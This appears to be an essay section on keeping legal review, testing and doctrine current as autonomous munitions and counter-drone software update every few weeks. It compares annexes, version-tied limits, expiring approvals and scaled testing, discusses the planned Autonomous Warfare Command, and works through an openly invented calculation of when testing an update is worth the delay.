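Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that testing and review can take longer than a company needs to develop the next version. They also argue that reviewing a system only when it is ready to enter service leaves officials always behind the technology, and that any fault they find then requires expensive changes to every version built on the faulty one. But they oppose simply cutting the reviews, partly because many rules that look unnecessary were written after accidents, some of them fatal.

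One proposal is to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. A lawyer could then question a target category before engineers had spent months on it. However, the company would decide whether to consult the advisers, and a company with something to hide would have the least reason to do so. An adviser who helped to shape a design may also be slow to find fault with it. A different lawyer should therefore make the final decision, based on a fixed version of the weapon.

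The Pentagon has chosen a shorter legal review for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov reports that lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need. That is fast enough for updates every six weeks, but a weekly update could arrive before the review of the previous one was finished.

Lawyers could also approve a range of changes in advance. An approval might cover any version that keeps the same list of targets, uses the same sensors and stays below a tested error rate in the same surroundings. Lawyers would review an update only if it fell outside those limits, though someone would have to test each version to find out.

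### One update, four remedies

Armed forces have several ways to keep doctrine accurate between full revisions. To compare them, suppose that version 12 of the munition's software adds truck-mounted launchers to the targets it recognizes. Engineers had to retrain the software to add them, which may also have changed how it classifies tanks and tractors. The doctrine for version 11 allowed crews to leave the munition unsupervised over farmland by day.

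| Remedy | What happens when version 12 arrives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stable principles with a fast-changing annex | The rule that a person confirms targets near civilian traffic stays. A new page in the annex covers launchers | The command that owns the annex |
| Limits tied to a software version | The permission covers version 11 only, so a person approves each attack until testers clear version 12 | Nobody has to act to end the permission. A named official restores it |
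| Approvals that expire | The munition's 90-day approval still has a month to run, so crews use version 12 under the old rules until then | The official who renews the approval |
| Tests scaled to the change | Automated tests compare the two versions, and live trials then cover launchers and similar lorries | An independent tester, using criteria set in advance |

Annexes are the easiest remedy to introduce, because armed forces already separate doctrine from tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which they can revise more quickly. Deciding what to put in the annex is harder. "Use the munition unsupervised over open farmland" depends on version 11's error rate, even though it sounds like a lasting principle. Writers could ask whether each sentence would still be right if the software made ten times as many mistakes, and move it to the annex if it wouldn't.

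Limits tied to a version are safer because a new version does not inherit the old one's permissions unless someone renews them. But a crew that wants to keep unsupervised mode may put off installing version 12, even if it also corrects a weakness that the enemy is exploiting. If a unit has munitions with both old and new software, the supervisor needs to know which kind each decision concerns. The munition could display its version on the supervisor's screen and block any mode that version is not cleared for. Allies also need to see the version, since theirs may be older than the one covered in the American publication they are reading.

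Expiry dates help with changes that come without a software update, such as a new kind of enemy camouflage. They are a poor way to catch updates, because a 90-day approval will normally span two versions of software that changes every six weeks. Officials may also renew an approval without looking closely, especially during a war. The Pentagon has tried expiry dates on its own rules, including the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which was due to lapse on 21 November 2022 unless officials acted first. Its replacement took effect two months after that date, though officials may have extended the old text in the meantime. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists the requirement to reissue directives within set periods as one reason for the update.

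Matching the amount of testing to the size of the change saves the most effort, but people often misjudge that size. For example, version 12 might add one item to a list of targets, but the retraining may have affected every other item. Testers can check with little effort by running both versions on the same stored pictures, a form of differential testing, the term used in the Department of Defense's testing manual. Suppose the versions give different results for 60 of 10,000 pictures. Testers can examine those 60 in an afternoon. If 45 of them show lorries at dusk, the testers can begin their live trials with lorries at dusk.

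Comparing two versions on the stored pictures cannot reveal a mistake that both make. The pictures also become a weaker test with use, because developers who learn how each version scored can adjust the next one until it passes. Testers guard against this by withholding one set of pictures from developers, and the manual requires a plan for adding to that set.

A force can combine the remedies. For example, on the day version 12 arrives, the force suspends the munition's permission for unsupervised attacks. Testers finish the automated comparison on day 2 and the live trials on day 20, and the force issues the new annex on day 22. If updates arrive every six weeks, crews then have the full permission for 20 days before version 13 arrives.

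With weekly updates, they would never get it back. The force would have to release changes to target recognition less often, perhaps twice a year, while still updating radios and navigation every week. That works only if the engineers have kept the two kinds of software separate enough that a change in one does not affect the other.

### Who decides what is material?

A material change is one large enough that earlier tests or approvals no longer cover the weapon. The first person to judge whether a change is material will often work for the programme that wants the update. The testing manual makes the programme manager responsible for the criteria that trigger new tests, and under Directive 3000.09 the service that owns a weapon must submit it for senior review. A working group can advise whether a review is necessary, but only if the service asks.

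DOT&E can order further tests when a weapon changes, but the 2025 cuts left it with fewer people to spot the changes that need testing. For counter-drone weapons, Task Force 401 coordinates safety reviews, though published accounts of the memo do not identify who decides whether a change is material.

A force could leave less to judgement by listing changes that are always material, such as new targets, retrained recognition software, a different firing threshold and new lost-link behaviour. An independent tester could decide the remaining cases, and the programme would have to explain in writing why it considered a change minor.

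Doctrine writers need to hear about minor changes too. An update that cuts a munition's endurance by ten minutes may create no new danger to civilians and need no safety review, but the officer planning how long the munition can search before dark needs to know about it.

### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also trying to solve the problem by reorganising. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and created Project Agincourt to build it. Owen West, who took leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's powers and 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander. They want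 the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

As of early December 2026, the command does not exist, and sources disagree on what the law requires to create it. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as President Trump did when he re-established Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need new legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

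The office behind the project already coordinates spending on autonomous systems and is developing a way of buying them that connects operators, developers and manufacturers. Each armed service will also create its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

West and Strasiser told industry in a 19 October letter that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", MeriTalk reports. They are right that a certificate can't replace a weapon that works, but commanders still need a written record of which version worked, and where. Testing can also find faults that would be dangerous to discover in combat.

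A single command could make doctrine easier to keep up to date by holding one register of software versions, issuing the annexes and warning every unit when any unit finds a fault. The plan to let commanders in the Pacific and Europe choose different mixes of weapons makes this register more necessary, because a tactic that suits one region's equipment may not suit the other's.

The Senate's draft defence bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. The people who write tactics would get test results sooner, but the command would be testing weapons that it is also responsible for fielding quickly. An outside tester would need the power to challenge the command's decisions about which changes are material.

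### When is it worth waiting?

The argument for releasing updates quickly is strong when an enemy is already exploiting a weakness, because crews depend on software known to be faulty while the correction is tested. An update may also protect civilians, for example by enabling a weapon to recognise an ambulance that the old version missed.

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to find faults or fix them. More months of testing would have changed little for Patriot before 2003, because nobody had fully acted on the faults that its tests had already exposed. But extended testing of a retrained classifier may reveal that it now makes more mistakes at night, which crews could otherwise learn only by attacking the wrong vehicle.

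Whether testing an update is worth the delay depends partly on how often a base is attacked and how reliably the tests find faults, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose ten drones a week attack a base. The old software lets three through and an update would let one through, so two weeks of testing would allow four extra hits. Suppose also that one update in 20 has a hidden fault that would make the defences shoot down a friendly helicopter, and that the tests would always find it. Waiting is then worthwhile if losing the helicopter would be worse than 80 drone hits, because 4 divided by 1/20 is 80. At a base that sees one drone a week, the threshold is eight hits. If the tests would find the fault only half the time, both thresholds double.

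The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of a hidden fault in an untried weapon. But they suggest that a single rule for all counter-drone weapons would be a mistake. A base under nightly attack can reasonably accept an update that a quiet base beside a civilian airport should refuse until testers have finished checking it.

A force can often install the update at once and limit how crews use it. A person could approve every shot while the tests continue, or one battery could try the new version before the others receive it. During a mass attack, there may be no time for approvals. The commander then has to choose between an old version with known faults and a new one with unknown faults. The commander also needs to know before the attack how to switch back.
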